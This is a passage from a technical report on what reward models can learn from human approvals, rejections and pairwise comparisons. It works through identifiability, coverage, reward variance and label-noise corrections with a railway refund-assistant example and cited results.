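where ℓ₊ is the loss for scoring an output as if it should be accepted and ℓ₋ the loss for scoring it as if it should be rejected. The middle term penalises high scores on all of the robot's behaviour. The last term subtracts the part of that penalty that comes from the successful attempts, which it estimates from the demonstrations. What remains is the loss on failures, which cannot be negative. A large neural network can nevertheless fit a finite sample so closely that the estimate falls below zero, so Xu and Denil use a published correction that stops it near zero. They tested the method on one standard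 benchmark and two robotic manipulation tasks with camera images, and report that it outperformed a strengthened version of adversarial imitation by a large margin.

They also apply the idea to a reward model trained on human scores. The "approvals" are the situations that people have scored, where the reward model is reliable, and the robot's own experience is an unlabelled mixture of reliable and unreliable situations. A second classifier learns to recognise the reliable ones, and the robot receives no reward in the others. This keeps the robot from exploiting the reward model's errors far from the training data, but it also ignores good behaviour that nobody has scored.

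Even after the samples are relabelled, the loss above is correct only if the demonstrations are a random sample of the successes in the unlabelled data. An expert may succeed in different ways from the robot, and last month's approvals may not represent what the assistant writes now. In the four-answer example, developers could avoid the second problem by comparing the approvals with drafts from the version of the assistant that the staff reviewed. The ratios would then stay at 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 however the assistant changed, but they would be useless for answers that the old version never gave.

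The share η is also unknown, and it rises as the robot improves. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same loss and sets η to 0.5 throughout. For the four answers, that would give approval rates of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The ranking is right, but the ticket-office answer would be at 0.5, neither mostly approved nor mostly rejected, when the staff approve it 60% of the time.

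Work on language models has used unlabelled outputs more cautiously. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024), a reward model first learns from human comparisons, then labels more pairs of answers itself and retrains on the ones it is confident about. The resulting models performed nearly as well as models trained on the same amount of human-labelled data. *GRAM* (2025) also combines unlabelled data with human comparisons and reports accuracy 11 points higher than an ordinary reward model's on a standard test, though part of the gain may come from other changes to the training. Both methods get more out of a limited number of human judgements, but they still need some judgements that one answer is worse than another.

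### Smooth distributions

The worst cases for approvals put half of the probability on an unacceptable output that the learner has no reason to expect. Lee and colleagues rule this out with an assumption about D. The learner has a sample from a *reference distribution* R, and for every set S of outputs

D(S) ≤ R(S)^(1/q)/σ,

where σ is a known number between 0 and 1 and q is a known number of at least 1. Anything common under D must therefore not be too rare under R. If half of the reference sample comes from D and half from elsewhere, the condition holds with σ = ½ and q = 1. If R instead spreads its probability evenly over a million outputs, the same σ and q ensure that no single output has a probability above two in a million under D.

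Under this assumption, every class of finite VC dimension d is learnable from approvals and reference outputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner needs about (d + ln(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q) of each. Lee and colleagues call this positive-only learning, but the reference sample is a weaker form of unlabelled data, since it need not come from the assistant that the company will use. Drafts from an older assistant would do if they include every kind of answer that the new one gives more than rarely.

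An imperfect reference sample requires a different rule. In an example from Lee and colleagues, outputs are numbers, each candidate accepts everything on one side of a threshold, and the reference sample covers the range from −2 to 2 evenly. The approvals cover the range from −1 to 1. The data would be the same whether D covered −2 to 1 and the target was everything from −1 upwards, or D covered −1 to 2 and the target was everything up to 1. Choosing either candidate would misclassify a third of the outputs if the other were the target, but accepting only the numbers from −1 to 1 is right in both cases.

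Their algorithm finds such answers by repeatedly applying the rule of accepting the fewest unlabelled outputs, with a small tolerance for missed approvals. After each round, it removes the reference outputs that the current answer rejects. The final answer accepts only what every round accepted. In the example, the first round might accept everything up to 1. The second would then accept everything from −1 upwards, because that rejects the most remaining reference outputs.

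The assumption matters for reinforcement learning because training changes D. Lee and colleagues note that their approach extends to cases where only the KL divergence of D from the reference is bounded. The usual RLHF objective penalises this quantity, with the fine-tuned model as the reference. But a modest KL divergence permits large changes in rare answers. By this report's own calculation, a divergence of 1 (in natural logarithms) allows an answer's probability to rise from one in a million to nearly one in ten. The reference sample would have to be large enough to include such an answer while it was still rare.

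### When absence becomes evidence

Approvals can also be enough on their own if the learner knows how the source chooses them. For example, the railway's developers might know that approved answers are chosen at random and that one in ten would promise a refund if refunds were allowed. Seeing 44 approved answers without such a promise would then multiply the odds in favour of the narrow set, which excludes these promises, by about a hundred.

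Even Gold's class becomes learnable if the learner knows, for each candidate set on the list, the probability distribution that approvals would follow if that set were the target. Each distribution gives every member of its set some probability and everything else none. After n random approvals, the learner names the first candidate whose distribution assigns every output a probability within n^(−1/3) of its observed frequency. The frequencies approach the true probabilities faster than this tolerance shrinks, so from some point on the target always passes the test. Every earlier candidate assigns a different probability to at least one output, so it eventually fails for good. With probability 1, the learner settles on the target.

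The adversary that defeated every learner on Gold's class timed its examples according to the learner's guesses. A source that draws examples with known probabilities cannot do this. Suppose that when the target is the set of all numbers, the number i is drawn with probability 1/2ⁱ. On average, one approved example in eight should then be greater than 3. If 35 approved examples in a row are all 3 or less, the set of all numbers is a poor explanation, since the chance of such a run is below 1%.

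Horning's thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969), used this kind of reasoning to learn probabilistic grammars from correct sentences, with a preference for simpler grammars. Angluin's *Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples* (1988) separated the effect of random examples from the effect of knowing their distribution. If the learner knows only that the examples are random, it can identify no more classes than from a text. It can identify more if the distribution comes from a suitable list that it knows in advance. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that Gold's class has no rate of learning from random approvals. Their result is compatible with the argument above because their learner does not know the distribution.

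Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *"Ideal Learning" of Natural Language*, assume only that the examples come from a process a computer could simulate. Their learner considers all such processes, gives simpler ones more weight, and predicts each new item from the weighted average. This limits how much the learner can overgeneralise. If the true process starts with weight w, the average gives any sequence of examples at least w times its true probability. The expected KL divergence between the true predictions and the learner's, summed over all steps, is therefore at most ln(1/w). At a step where the learner gives probability u to unacceptable items, the divergence is at least u, so the sum of these probabilities over an endless run is, on average, at most ln(1/w). For example, if the true process had a starting weight of one in a thousand, a learner that never saw a rejection and produced one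 item at each step would produce, on average, fewer than seven unacceptable items in total. No program can carry out the full calculation over all computable processes, so the result describes the information in the examples and doesn't predict what a child or a language model will learn from them.

Linguists and psychologists have argued over the same inference when explaining how children learn grammar. English speakers say "give the museum a painting" and "give a painting to the museum". They also say "donate a painting to the museum", but most would not say "donate the museum a painting". A child who extends the pattern from "give" to "donate" will hear nothing that contradicts it unless someone corrects the mistake. If such corrections are rare or children ignore them, an innate restriction on grammars is supposed to prevent this kind of mistake.

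One reply is that children have *indirect negative evidence*. Even without being corrected, they can notice that an expected sentence never comes. Suppose a child expects speakers whose grammar allows both patterns to use each half of the time. Under that grammar, the chance of hearing "donate" twenty times, always in the same pattern, is about one in a million.

But this reply depends on how often the pattern is expected to occur. If a permitted pattern occurs in only 1% of uses, twenty examples will lack it 82% of the time. The child would need about 460 examples to reduce that chance to 1%. A given child never hears most acceptable sentences, so the child must also know which absences count as evidence. And people don't choose sentences at random from everything their grammar allows, because they talk about what is in front of them. Those who reject the innate restriction on grammars therefore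 have to explain how the child acquires suitable expectations about what speakers say. Those expectations may be easier to learn than a grammar, but the mathematics takes them as given.

Training on likelihood makes a similar inference automatically. A language model trained on many examples of "donate" in one pattern gives less probability to the other, and fine-tuning on the railway's thousand answers makes promises of a refund less likely. This inference is justified if the answers are a random sample of what is acceptable. If they are not, a learner that assumes random sampling can become more confident in the wrong conclusion with every approval. By contrast, a correct rejection of the £40 promise rules out the broad set regardless of how the staff came to read that draft.

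## What a reward model learns from labels and from comparisons

A reward model learns from people's judgments to score each answer, rather than to identify the set of acceptable answers. If it learns from approvals alone, the scores have no upper limit. Adding rejections makes each score correspond to a specific approval rate. Comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of answers to the same question, which is enough for reinforcement learning but not for deciding whether an answer is good enough to send.

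### Scores from approvals and rejections

Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to question x, and let the model's estimate of the probability that people approve the answer be

σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)).

This is the *logistic function*. It turns a score of 0 into a probability of 50%, a score of 2.2 into about 90%, and a score of −2.2 into about 10%.

For an approved answer with score r, developers minimise the loss −ln σ(r). The loss is 0.69 at a score of 0, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5, and it keeps falling as the score rises without ever reaching zero. By our own derivation, the slope of the loss is σ(r) − 1, which is negative at every score, so each training step pushes the score up, though by less and less. If training adjusts the score directly in small steps, the score grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps.

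Training can also raise the scores of answers that nobody approved, such as the £40 promise, for instance by increasing a constant term in the reward model's final layer. Developers can stop training early or penalise large scores, but the resulting scores then depend on when they stopped or how large the penalty was.

A rejection contributes the loss −ln(1 − σ(r)), which pushes the score down. If people approve an answer a share p of the time, the average loss is

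−p ln σ(r) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(r)),

and its slope is σ(r) − p. The slope is zero only when σ(r) = p, so the best score is ln(p/(1 − p)). Among the railway's four answers to the refund question, the link to the refund form (approved 90% of the time) gets 2.20, the ticket-office answer (60%) gets 0.41 and the voucher (30%) gets −0.85. The staff never approve the £40 promise, so its score falls without limit. When people always agree about an answer, its score still runs off in one direction, but the sign is right.

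These values also depend on the developers keeping approvals and rejections in their natural proportions. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) warns against rebalancing such data. The staff approve 60% of the drafts, so developers who want equal numbers of approvals and rejections might discard a third of the approvals. That lowers every score by 0.41, and the estimated approval rates become 86%, 50% and 22%. The ranking stays the same, but the ticket-office answer now appears as likely to be rejected as approved.

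### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that answer y beats answer y′ to the same question as

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

If we add any number c(x) to the scores of all the answers to question x, it cancels in every difference, so the probabilities stay the same. No other change to the scores has this property. Suppose that r and s are two sets of scores that give the same probability for every pair. Since σ never takes the same value twice, the differences must agree:

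s(x, y) − s(x, y′) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

Rearranging this shows that s(x, y) − r(x, y) is the same for every answer to the question. Comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to one constant for each question.

In the railway's example, we can subtract 3 from every score.

| Answer | Score | Approval rate | Score minus 3 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the refund form | 2.20 | 0.9 | −0.80 | 0.31 |
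| Refers to the ticket office | 0.41 | 0.6 | −2.59 | 0.07 |
| Offers a voucher | −0.85 | 0.3 | −3.85 | 0.02 |

Under either set of scores, the link beats the ticket-office answer 86% of the time and the voucher 95% of the time, and the ticket-office answer beats the voucher 78% of the time. But the staff approve two of the answers more often than not under the first set, and usually reject all three under the second.

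We can find the missing information with a calculation made for this report, which builds comparisons out of separate verdicts. The staff judge two answers independently, and we keep only the cases in which they approve one and reject the other. If the approval rates are p and q, the first answer wins these cases with odds of p(1 − q) to q(1 − p). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores ln(p/(1 − p)) and ln(q/(1 − q)). For rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the odds are 0.36 to 0.06, or 6 to 1, and for 0.31 and 0.07 they are also about 6 to 1. The two situations differ in the cases we discarded. In the first, the staff approve both answers 54% of the time and reject both 4% of the time. In the second, they approve both 2% of the time and reject both 64% of the time.

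Losing a comparison is therefore not the same as being rejected. The ticket-office answer loses to the link six times out of seven but beats the voucher seven times out of nine, although the staff's opinion of it stays the same. Every comparison has one loser, so half of the answers in a preference dataset are labeled "rejected", however good or bad the assistant that wrote them was.

Asking people how much better one answer is than another does not supply the missing constant. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from the data for early versions of Claude, which runs from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. An annotator can strongly prefer one answer when both are good or when both are bad. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method that learns from the strength of preferences, also recovers scores only up to a constant.

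The constant c(x) doesn't change which language model is best under reinforcement learning, because adding it to all the scores for a question changes the objective by the same amount whatever the language model does. It doesn't affect rejection sampling either, which uses only the ranking of answers within each question. But the constant matters when developers use a score to decide whether the assistant should send its best draft or pass the customer to a member of staff. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effect on later training, not by its raw scores.

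### Where the winners and losers come from

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that scores underlie people's choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start instead from the pairs in the dataset and ask what the fitted scores mean. They prove that if the winner and the loser for each question come independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋, some set of scores fits the comparisons perfectly. Up to a constant, the score of an answer is

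ln(p₊(y | x)/p₋(y | x)).

So the score measures how much more often an answer turns up among the winners than among the losers.

If the railway's developers pair random approvals with random rejections, the link makes up 60% of the winners and 10% of the losers, the ticket-office answer 30% of each, and the voucher 10% of the winners and 35% of the losers. Their scores are then 1.79, 0 and −1.25. Each is 0.41 below the correct score, a gap that depends only on the overall approval rate, which could not be determined from approvals and unlabelled drafts either. If the developers use unlabelled drafts as the losers, the differences between the scores shrink, and the model predicts that the link beats the ticket-office answer 60% of the time, when the true figure is 86%.

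The same formula applies to pairs like those in Olmo 3, where a large model wrote the chosen answer and a small model wrote the rejected one. If the two models wrote their answers independently, a reward model fitted to such pairs learns how much more likely the large model is to write a given answer than the small model is.

Real preferences may not fit any set of scores. Lambert notes that complicated preferences can be intransitive, or circular. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times out of three, the best-fitting scores are all equal and predict a 50% chance for each answer in every pair. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the pairs in the data. In an artificial test with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8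 percentage points when some set of scores could match the true probabilities exactly and 6.6 when none could. Pukdee and colleagues warn that a poor fit is likely when people produce the better answer by editing the worse one, because the two answers are then far from independent.

### Letting people reject every answer

Rho and Lee restore the zero point by giving annotators an *outside option*, which is to reject all the answers on offer. If the answers have scores R₁ to R_J, an annotator chooses answer i with probability

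e^(R_i)/(1 + e^(R₁) + … + e^(R_J)).

The 1 in the denominator is the outside option's term, since that option's score is zero by definition. With only one answer on offer, the formula becomes σ(R), the approval probability from before. A positive score means that people would choose the answer rather than reject it more than half the time.

Letting annotators reject both answers separates the two situations that comparisons could not. Suppose an annotator sees the link and the ticket-office answer. If the answers have approval rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the annotator rejects both 9% of the time. After we subtract 3 from both scores, this rises to 66%.

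A company can also set a stricter standard. For refund promises, it might require an estimated approval rate of at least 95%, which corresponds to a score of 2.94. The zero point can differ between questions, since people tolerate small errors in a poem that they would not tolerate in a timetable. Rho and Lee therefore measure every score against a threshold that depends on the question.

Some preference data already contain this information, but developers don't always use it. According to Rho and Lee, the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset had a label for pairs in which neither answer was valid, and its makers used the label only to remove those pairs.

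Without a threshold, a system that writes N answers and sends the highest-scoring one always sends something, even when all N are bad. In an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, Rho and Lee found that the number of unacceptable answers chosen more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. Their alternative writes the answers in small batches, stops as soon as one passes the threshold, and can decline to answer if none does. It reduced these failures by 70% when tuned for reliability and was 22% faster on average when tuned for speed. The experiment covers only one fairly narrow task, and the annotators' choices are a noisy guide to whether an answer is acceptable.

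Once drafts are ranked, a few absolute labels can be enough to identify the acceptable ones. Suppose comparisons have correctly ranked a thousand drafts for one question. The acceptable drafts could be the top none, the top one, and so on up to all thousand, which gives 1,001 possible sets. Labeling a draft in the middle eliminates about half of these, and repeating this with the remaining sets finds the boundary with ten labels. This calculation was made for this report and assumes that the labels and the ranking contain no errors. It also covers only one question, and the labels don't determine which drafts are acceptable for another question unless the reward model can transfer the threshold.

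### Pairs with a hidden direction

Li and colleagues study learning from pairs in Gold's setting. At each step, their learner sees two outputs, exactly one of which belongs to the target set, but is not told which. Every acceptable output eventually appears in some pair, while some unacceptable ones may never appear.

Ordinary preference data show the direction of each pair, meaning which answer the annotator judged better. The impossibility results apply to pairs whose direction is hidden, so they do not limit what a reward model can learn from preferences. However, in the hidden-direction pairs one answer is always acceptable and the other unacceptable, which preference data do not guarantee. If the direction of such a pair were also known, the pair would be one approval and one rejection.

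For classes in which every candidate set contains something and leaves something out, Li and colleagues prove that a learner can identify a countable class from such pairs exactly when two conditions hold:

- A learner can identify the class from approvals, so every candidate has a tell-tale set.
- Any two candidates, neither of which contains the other, have at least one output in common and together include every possible output.

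The second condition is needed because the railway's style guide might accept only formal answers or only informal ones. Every pair would then consist of a formal and an informal answer, and the learner would never find out from the pairs which kind is acceptable, though a single approval would show which.

Candidate rules that overlap can cause the same problem. Suppose one rule allows vouchers and forbids cash, another does the reverse, and both allow timetable answers and forbid insults. An endless stream that pairs vouchers with cash and timetable answers with insults fits both rules. If the rules had no forbidden output in common, no pair containing a timetable answer could fit both, so the first such pair would eliminate one of them.

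Li and colleagues also compare four tasks: identifying the target from approvals or from pairs, and producing new members of it from approvals or from pairs. The comparison covers only countable classes of infinite sets, where each set leaves out at least one output. Identification from pairs is the hardest task, because a class that allows it also allows the other three. Producing new members from approvals is the easiest, because all these classes allow it. A class can allow identification from approvals without allowing production from pairs, and the reverse is also possible. In the table, A is an infinite set that leaves out infinitely many outputs.

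| Hypothesis class | Identify from approvals | Identify from pairs | Produce from approvals | Produce from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two infinite sets with nothing in common | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A, and A with any one output added | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A, and A with any one output removed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everything except one output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, any output is wrong for one of the two candidates, and the generator may never be able to tell from the pairs which candidate is the target. In the second row, the generator can output only members of A. In the third, it can go through a fixed list of A's members and will eventually pass the missing one.

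### When some pairs are false

On correct data, hiding the direction never makes identification easier than it is from approvals. This changes when an adversary may insert false observations. In the class that forbids exactly one output, a single false approval can defeat every learner. The adversary lists every possible output as approved. Only one of these approvals is false, whichever output is forbidden, so the learner sees the same stream for every target.

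With pairs, every correct observation contains the forbidden output. The learner of Li and colleagues uses this by counting, for each output it has seen, the pairs that do not contain it. It then names the output with the lowest count. Let the outputs be the numbers from 0 upwards, let 3 be forbidden, and let the stream begin

{3, 0}, {3, 1}, {0, 4}, {3, 2}, {3, 4}, {3, 5}.

The third pair is false, since 0 and 4 are both acceptable. After that pair, 0 and 3 are tied because each is missing from one pair, so the learner may name 0. The fourth pair breaks the tie. After six pairs, 3 is missing from one pair, 0 and 4 are each missing from four, and 1, 2 and 5 are each missing from five.

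The count for 3 rises only when the adversary inserts another false pair. Every other count grows forever, because infinitely many acceptable outputs must still appear, nearly all of them paired with 3. The learner therefore succeeds despite any finite number of false pairs, even without being told how many there are.

When the corruption budget is known to be k false pairs, the exact condition strengthens the two conditions above. Any two candidates, neither of which contains the other, must still include every output between them, but they must now share at least 2k + 1 outputs. Each candidate also needs a finite tell-tale set, and every smaller candidate inside it must lack at least 2k + 1 members of that set. The 2k arises because, when two candidates together include every output, any pair that shows a shared output contradicts at least one of them, and the adversary can choose which.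 It can present k pairs that contradict one candidate and k that contradict the other, showing 2k shared outputs without revealing which one is the target.

Approved examples can be a more robust signal than pairs. For any k of at least 1, Li and colleagues construct a class that a learner can identify from approved examples despite k false approvals, but cannot identify even from correct pairs. Each candidate consists of a common infinite set and one of many separate blocks of k + 1 outputs. The learner waits until it has seen a whole block approved, and k false approvals cannot complete a wrong block. With pairs, two candidates with different blocks leave some outputs outside both, so the same stream of pairs can be correct for either candidate.

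If the number of false pairs can grow without limit, however slowly, an adversary can make any two candidates produce the same stream. It repeats one uninformative pair nearly all the time and, in the rare places where a false pair is allowed, alternates between correct pairs for the first candidate and correct pairs for the second. A long stream is therefore not enough to protect the learner. Li and colleagues show that a learner still succeeds on classes whose candidates each leave out only a few outputs, with no omission in common, if correct pairs reveal new acceptable outputs faster than false pairs accumulate.

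### Answers that nobody compared

A reward model's scores are only as well founded as the judgments near them. Comparisons can be drawn as a network in which each answer is a point and a line connects any two answers that someone has compared. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), if the whole network is connected, the comparison probabilities determine all the scores up to a single constant. If the network falls into two parts, each part has its own constant. Annotators do not compare answers to different questions, so each question has a separate constant.

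With a finite dataset, the network of comparisons must also be strongly connected, a classical condition that *ResponseRank* cites. However we divide the answers into two groups, each group must win at least one comparison against the other. An answer that wins all its comparisons violates this condition, and its score keeps rising, just as an approved answer's score does when there are no rejections.

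Most answers in preference data are unique, so a reward model has to connect them through features they share. Suppose the score is a times the courtesy of the answer plus b times the money it promises. If both answers in every pair promise the same amount, the b term cancels out of every difference in score, so the data don't determine b. The model can then predict all the comparisons perfectly and still give the £40 promise any score. If b is positive, reinforcement learning will make the assistant promise more and more money. Labels on single answers also leave b undetermined if none of the labeled answers mentions money.

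Pukdee and colleagues measure such gaps with a number they call *connectivity*. For every two score functions the reward model could represent, they divide the disagreement on the compared pairs by the disagreement on the answers where developers will use the model, measuring both by squared differences. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. It is zero in the courtesy example. Their bound on the error in score differences is inversely proportional to connectivity. A large true difference between two scores also helps the model rank them correctly, because a smaller error cannot reverse their order.

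They tested this on four public preference datasets. For each, they added a linear final layer to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained only that layer on 10,000 pairs, and evaluated the result on general instructions from UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
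| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets emphasise safety, which may explain why they are poorly connected to the test questions. Four datasets are limited evidence, however, and the one with the lowest connectivity gave better accuracy than the one with the second lowest. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because the test used its own kind of question, and another reward model, not people, supplied the correct rankings. Pukdee and colleagues then varied connectivity alone in artificial data. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

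Coverage matters even more because reinforcement learning can make rare answers common. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites worst-case proofs that a learner needs roughly as many samples as the coverage ratio. This ratio measures how much more common the best language model's answers are under that model than under the starting one. If the ideal answer appears once in ten thousand of the starting model's answers, the learner may need on the order of ten thousand samples. The number grows exponentially with 1/τ, where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. These proofs apply even to learners that collect new comparisons during training.

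Developers can reduce the danger by being cautious about answers with little evidence. Suppose the staff have approved one answer 900 times out of 1,000 and another 2 times out of 2. A *greedy* rule picks the second answer because its estimated approval rate is higher. A *pessimistic* rule subtracts an allowance for uncertainty and picks the first. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives guarantees for both rules. The guarantee for the greedy rule requires the data to cover every answer that any candidate score function might rank first, while the guarantee for the pessimistic rule requires good coverage only of the best answer. But to set the allowance, developers need to know in advance how far the best available score function may be from the truth.

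### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be of little use in training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the answers that the language model currently gives to a question. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers, so it does not depend on the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

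Consider a language model with one adjustable number for each possible answer, where a higher number makes that answer more likely. Leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the starting model, each training step changes the number for answer y in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the current probability of the answer and r̄ is the average score. If all the likely answers score close to the average, hardly anything changes. Razin and colleagues prove for language models in general that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. This holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's scores. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus makes this minimum time ten times longer.

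Multiplying all the scores by a constant also changes the variance, but developers usually correct for that by normalising the scores. A subtler case is a reward model that gives the railway's three usual answers 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, and gives −1 to a string of gibberish that the assistant writes once in a million drafts. It ranks all four outputs correctly but barely separates the three that the assistant usually gives. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

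That comparison assumes exact gradients and the simple language model with one number per answer. The paper's experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the general point, and in some of them training on a reward model worked better than training on the true reward. Accuracy still matters, because training on a reward model with high variance and poor accuracy can quickly lead the assistant to give bad answers. The variance also depends on which answers a language model tends to give, so a reward model that works well for training one assistant may work poorly for another.

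A reward model trained on approvals alone may estimate an approval probability close to 1 for every answer. If developers use that probability as the reward, the reward's variance is close to zero and the assistant learns almost nothing.

Even with correct verdicts, training can be slow if the reward varies little between drafts. If the reward is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for an unacceptable one, and a share p of the drafts is acceptable, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half of the drafts are acceptable but only about 0.001 when one in a thousand is. On such a hard question, scores learned from comparisons can still rank the unacceptable answers and so give the training a direction, although at first the training moves towards answers that the staff would still reject.

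## Rejections that are wrong

Most of the guarantees so far assume that every label is correct. In practice, staff misread drafts, automatic tests miss faults, and customers give a thumbs-down to true answers they dislike. Random mistakes slow learning, but rejections keep most of their advantage. A few false labels chosen by an adversary remove that advantage for some classes but not others. Systematic mistakes do the most harm, because more data only makes the learner reproduce them more faithfully.

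### Random mistakes

Suppose each label is wrong with the same probability η, below ½, regardless of the output and of the other labels. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analysed this case in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988). The learner can't discard a candidate after one contradiction, because the target itself will contradict some labels. It can instead choose the candidate that contradicts the fewest. With N candidates, its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once it has

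2 ln(N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

labelled outputs. Angluin and Laird proved a bound of this form, and this version follows from a short calculation. Take a candidate that disagrees with the target on at least a share ε of outputs. Where the two disagree, a label contradicts the wrong candidate with probability 1 − η and the target with probability η. Each labelled output therefore adds, on average, at least ε(1 − 2η) more contradictions to the wrong candidate than to the target. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the wrong candidate has no more contradictions than the target after n outputs is at most e^(−nε²(1−2η)²/2). Adding this up over all N candidates gives the formula.

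With a million candidates and both ε and δ at 5%, the bound is about 13,400 labels if none are wrong. It rises to about 37,400 (2.8 times as many) at a flip rate of 0.2 and about 336,000 (25 times as many) at 0.4.

The same factor appears when staff judge a single draft. At a flip rate of 0.2, one rejection of the £40 promise multiplies the odds that it is unacceptable by only 4. Starting from even odds, it takes about 7 independent labels on average to reach odds of 99 to 1 either way. At a flip rate of 0.4, it takes about 60. The labels must come from people whose mistakes are independent, because an employee who has misunderstood the refund policy will give the same wrong verdict every time.

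Random mistakes therefore reduce the advantage of rejections but don't remove it. Similar bounds hold for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, so half-planes can still be learned from noisy approvals and rejections, although no learner can learn them from approvals alone.

### Different error rates for approvals and rejections

Let ρ₀ be the probability that an unacceptable output gets an approval, and ρ₁ the probability that an acceptable output gets a rejection. If people would approve an answer a share p of the time when they make no mistakes, the recorded approval rate is

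ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)p.

The railway's four answers have true approval rates of 90%, 60%, 30% and 0%. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.3, the recorded rates are 64%, 46%, 28% and 10%. The ranking is still right, but the ticket-office answer has fallen below 50%, so a reward model trained on these labels would give it a negative score even though the staff usually approve it.

If the two error rates sum to one, the term with p disappears and every answer has the same recorded rate. Staff who approve 70% of acceptable drafts and 70% of unacceptable ones provide no information about which drafts are acceptable, however many they read. If the sum is above one, the labels are informative again, but staff approve unacceptable answers more often than acceptable ones. Developers who know this can reverse the labels.

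Natarajan and colleagues showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) how to correct the training loss when the rates are known. Let ℓ₊ be the loss for treating an output as acceptable and ℓ₋ the loss for treating it as unacceptable. The corrected losses are

- for a recorded approval: ((1 − ρ₀)ℓ₊ − ρ₁ℓ₋) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)
- for a recorded rejection: ((1 − ρ₁)ℓ₋ − ρ₀ℓ₊) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

For an acceptable output, the recorded label is an approval with probability 1 − ρ₁ and a rejection with probability ρ₁. Averaging the two lines with these weights cancels ℓ₋ and leaves ℓ₊. For an unacceptable output, the corresponding average leaves ℓ₋. With the rates above, the loss for a recorded approval is 1.5ℓ₊ − 0.5ℓ₋. This pushes the learner more strongly towards accepting the output than ℓ₊ alone would, which makes up for the acceptable outputs that people wrongly rejected.

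The correction is right on average, but dividing by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ magnifies chance variation as ρ₀ + ρ₁ approaches one. Developers also have to estimate the two rates, and they can easily estimate the wrong quantity. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of mathematics problems in which over 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. This figure is different from ρ₁, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected. If the checker rejected half of all answers and approved only correct ones, 69 of every 100 answers would be correct and 19 of those would be rejected, so ρ₁ would be about 28%.

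### Comparisons recorded the wrong way round

A rater who mislabels a comparison swaps the winner and the loser. Raters may make this error more often in one direction, for instance by favouring whichever answer appears first. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under stated conditions, two different error rates affect the expected loss in the same way as a single common rate ε, because listing the two answers in the opposite order turns one kind of error into the other.

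Reversed comparisons bring the scores closer together. The link to the refund form should beat the ticket-office answer 86% of the time. If a fifth of comparisons are reversed, it wins 71% of the time, and the difference between the scores falls from 1.79 to 0.92.

In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied the 2013 correction to direct preference optimisation. They multiply the usual loss by 1 − ε, subtract ε times the loss for the opposite preference, and divide the result by 1 − 2ε. They proved that, for a simple class of language models trained on data with good coverage, the shortfall from the best model grows as 1/(1 − 2ε). Keeping the shortfall constant therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, the same factor as in Angluin and Laird's bound.

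A *symmetric* loss avoids having to know ε. If z is the winner's score minus the loser's, the loss is symmetric when ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same number C. The average loss under flips is then

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εC,

which is smallest for the same scores as the loss without flips. The usual loss, −ln σ(z), is not symmetric, but 1 − σ(z) is. This robustness has a price, by a calculation worked out here. If an answer wins a share p of its comparisons with another, the average of the loss 1 − σ(z) is p − (2p − 1)σ(z). For any p above one half, this keeps falling as z grows. The scores then show which answer people prefer but no longer how often they prefer it.

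### Training against a checker that makes mistakes

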